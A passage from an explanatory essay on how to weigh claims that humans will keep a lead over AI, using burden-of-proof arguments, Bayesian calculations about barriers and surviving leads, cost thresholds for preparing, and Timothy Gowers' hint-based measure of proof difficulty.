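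Sometimes the burden of proof should fall on one side because that side has the evidence. Aijaz and colleagues compare this to income tax, where taxpayers document their earnings because they can do so more easily than the tax office can. AI companies likewise know what their unreleased models can do and how often they fail. A company that says its internal model outperforms every radiologist can publish its tests, which skeptics can't run without access to the model.

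Another popular rule is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs well-known arguments about AI risk, finds this premise in the investor Marc Andreessen's case against the idea that AI could destroy humanity, along with an unstated premise that the idea is extraordinary. The rule doesn't help until both sides agree on which claims are extraordinary. Some people would find it extraordinary for a machine to out-negotiate every diplomat, while others would find it extraordinary if brains had a skill that no other arrangement of matter could match.

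In terms of probability, an extraordinary claim is one that starts out very unlikely. Someone who gives a claim a 1% chance needs evidence that is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false to reach 50%. Someone who starts at 30% needs a factor of only about 2.3. So when people disagree about how much proof to demand, they often just disagree about how plausible the claim was to begin with.

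### What we can learn from finding nothing

Both sides also argue from a lack of evidence. Optimists say there is no barrier because nobody knows of one, and skeptics say no machine will ever match a great negotiator because none has so far. Logicians since John Locke have treated such arguments from ignorance as fallacies. But Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir observe that scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative results. Oaksford and Hahn conclude in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004) that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones.

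*A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) compares two arguments from a lack of contrary evidence. One is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. The other is that a drug isn't toxic because a proper test produced no toxic effects. The drug argument is much stronger, because a proper test would probably have revealed any toxicity, while nobody has a reliable way to detect ghosts. The strength of such an argument also depends on how likely the conclusion was before anyone looked for evidence.

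We can apply this to "no known barrier". Let b be the chance of a barrier before anyone looks, and s the chance that researchers would have found it by now if it existed. If we ignore false alarms, then after a search that finds nothing,

P(barrier) = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)]

Suppose that b is 20%:

| Chance that researchers would have found a real barrier | Chance of a barrier after they find none |
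|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |

For mathematical barriers, 90% is probably too high. Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, which would limit every computer in the world, but no one has proved it in more than fifty years of trying. For a skill like diplomacy, hardly anyone has looked systematically for a barrier.

AI Impacts argues partly from ignorance when it writes that we know of no reason to think human brains are near the limits of possible intelligence. It admits that it hasn't seen a careful accounting of how much higher intelligence could go. But it also gives positive reasons to think it could go higher, such as the limits that birth and food supply placed on the brain, so its case is stronger than a pure argument from ignorance.

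The strength of the skeptics' version depends on how hard developers have tried. Walton describes a thorough FBI investigation that finds no evidence that a man called Bob is a Soviet spy. That is a decent reason to think he isn't one, but the lack of evidence would mean little if the FBI had never investigated him. Similarly, twenty years of failure by well-funded companies would be some evidence that AI can't surpass humans at negotiation. The human lead in translating medical texts into Tetun is much weaker evidence of a limit if few developers have tried to end it.

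### Between "not impossible" and "on its way"

Nobody has shown that people can't build a city on the floor of the Pacific, but that is no reason to expect one. The same can be true of machine skills. A superhuman negotiator might be possible but too difficult to build, feasible but unprofitable, or two hundred years away.

When a proof of impossibility fails, we lose a reason to believe in a barrier, so our estimate should go back to roughly where it was before the proof appeared. Guerzhoy's rebuttal is therefore a good reason to stop citing van Rooij's theorem against human-like AI, but not a reason to expect such AI soon.

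Someone judging whether AI will surpass the best human negotiators can spread their belief over many outcomes, unlike a jury, which has to choose between guilty and not guilty. They might put the chance at 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050, with a 10% chance that it never happens. Other people can then ask where each number came from, which is more productive than arguing over who has the burden of proof.

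### How a surviving lead changes the odds

Suppose that either a barrier protects a human lead forever or nothing protects it. If nothing does, assume that machines have a 10% chance of ending it each year. The chance that an unprotected lead lasts ten years is then

0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35

A lead protected by a barrier is certain to last. So if the lead is still there after ten years, the odds of a barrier (the chance that there is one divided by the chance that there isn't) rise by a factor of 1 / 0.35, or about 2.9. For someone who began with a 20% chance of a barrier, the odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.71, which is a probability of 42%.

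The factor depends on the 10% figure, which depends on how hard people are working to close the gap. Ten years of survival would multiply the odds of a barrier by only 1.2 if the yearly chance were 2%, but by 35 if it were 30%.

We usually know more than whether the lead survived. Suppose the gap between people and machines also halved during those ten years. A shrinking gap is more typical of a lead that will soon end, though machines could halve a gap and then hit a barrier. Say the gap halves for 60% of the unprotected leads that last ten years and for 15% of the protected ones. The halving multiplies the odds of a barrier by 0.15 / 0.60, or 0.25. Combining this with the factor of 2.87 from survival gives 2.87 × 0.25 ≈ 0.72, so the ten years as a whole count slightly against a barrier.

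| Chance of a barrier at the start | If we know only that the lead survived | If the gap also halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 13% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 42% | 15% |
| 50% | 74% | 42% |

Two people can agree on all this evidence and still reach very different conclusions. After the same ten years of survival, one who started at 5% reaches 13% and one who started at 50% reaches 74%. More years of the same evidence would narrow the gap only slowly, so they would do better to discuss their starting points. They could base these on the record of past human leads, or on a specific mechanism that might stop machines.

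The calculation also leaves out the possibility that no barrier exists but machines are slow to end the human lead. Suppose we start with a 10% chance of a barrier, a 45% chance that machines have a 10% chance of ending the lead each year, and a 45% chance that their yearly chance is only 1%. If the lead survives ten years, the probability of a barrier rises from 10% to 15%, while the probability of slow progress rises from 45% to 61%. A long-lived human lead is therefore much stronger evidence that the problem is difficult than that it is impossible.

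### When to prepare

The costs of being wrong can tell us when to act. Imagine an agency of Icelandic translators that is considering whether to retrain its staff to edit machine drafts. Let p be the probability that machines overtake the translators within five years. If the agency retrains and machines stay behind, it wastes an amount a. If it does nothing and machines pull ahead, it loses an extra amount b that retraining would have saved. The expected loss from retraining needlessly is (1 − p)a, and the expected loss from being unprepared is pb. Retraining is the better choice when pb is larger than (1 − p)a, which means

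p > a / (a + b)

If needless retraining would waste €20,000 and being unprepared would cost €180,000, retraining is worthwhile when the chance that AI will overtake the translators is above 10%. A manager who puts that chance at 25% should retrain the staff, even while believing that the translators will probably stay ahead.

Suppose the manager is thinking of dismissing the translators instead. If machines stay behind, the agency loses €180,000 of business. If machines pull ahead, keeping the translators costs it €20,000 in unnecessary wages. The threshold for dismissing them is therefore 90%, so at 25% the manager should keep them. Someone who opposes retraining has to argue that p is below 10%, while someone who proposes dismissals has to argue that it is above 90%. Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists should also have had to meet a high threshold, because hospitals can't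 quickly replace specialists they failed to train.

Criminal courts demand strong evidence for the same reason. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

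*The Three AI Pills* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, makes a similar distinction about AI policy. Mowshowitz argues that most measures under serious consideration in August 2026 had low costs and high benefits, so supporting them did not require believing in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. His examples include safety testing, auditing and more alignment research. He adds that people who do expect superintelligence soon will also want measures with real downsides.

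The formula is easy to abuse, because a large enough b makes almost any precaution look worthwhile. If being unprepared would cost a million times as much as preparing, a one-in-a-million chance is enough to justify preparing. So the estimates of b and p must both be justified. Money spent on one remote danger also isn't available for another.

### Questions to ask about a claimed limit

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the maximum grew barely faster than n, but the model's proof showed that it can be at least n<sup>1+ε</sup> for some fixed ε above 0. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain and comment on the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. One of them, Timothy Gowers, considers whether AI has overtaken mathematicians or is just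 good at certain kinds of problems.

Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. A hypothetical book would give common hints short codes, so that "look for a counterexample" takes a single bit. An expert without the hints could try all 2<sup>k</sup> sequences of k bits, so Gowers proposes a difficulty of roughly 2<sup>k</sup> + t, where t is the time needed to complete the proof with the hints. Surprising hints should count for more, and "look for a counterexample" was surprising here because most experts believed the conjecture.

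His impression is that the disproof needed fairly few hints. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture needed many more. People might therefore still lead at finding proofs that take a long series of hints. Here are six questions to ask about the claim that they will keep this lead:

1. What is the skill, who is the comparison group, and who chose the measure? The skill is finding proofs that need many hints, and the comparison is with expert mathematicians. But nobody can yet measure the length of a hint sequence, and Gowers says he is "speculating wildly". A defender of the human lead could decide after each AI success that the problem must have needed few hints. Experts would have to make their estimates before a machine tried the problem.

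2. Is the claim about what is possible, what people can build, what present methods can do, or when it will happen? Gowers asks whether the human advantage, if it exists, will last another two years. He thinks it unlikely that anyone could identify something mathematicians do that current models can't do at all, even in principle. So the claim concerns speed and dates, and a permanent lead would need a separate argument.

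3. What would stop machines, or carry them past us? Gowers can see only one way for the lead to last, which is for AI to search through possible hints much less efficiently than people do for some fundamental reason. He sees no obvious sign of this in the model's written reasoning, though he allows that the writing may leave out a lot of the work. The factor 2<sup>k</sup> grows equally fast for everyone, so it doesn't favor people unless their intuition removes more of the wrong turns.

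4. What should we expect to see if the claim is false? If AI could find only proofs with few hints, we might expect its successes to be mostly counterexamples, which Gowers finds easier to imagine a machine reaching by luck. But in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a smaller share of AI's results than of people's. The same post opens with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic obtained with Claude models in November. Both facts count against the claim. They don't refute it, because a famous problem may need few hints. Daniel Litt, another contributor to the paper by Alon and colleagues, points to well-known conjectures, such as the sensitivity conjecture, that turned out to have fairly short, clever proofs.

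5. What result would settle it? Researchers could take theorems that someone has proved but not published, and give the same hints, one at a time, to models and to experts who don't know the proofs. If the models regularly needed more hints than the experts, people would have a measurable lead. Repeating the test every six months would show whether it was shrinking.

6. What decision depends on the answer? A doctoral student might sensibly spend a month learning to work with AI systems even if the lead had only a 20% chance of disappearing before graduation. Giving up mathematics would require much better evidence. It would also require evidence about other parts of the work, such as building theories and asking interesting questions, where Gowers guesses that AI will soon reach a high level too.
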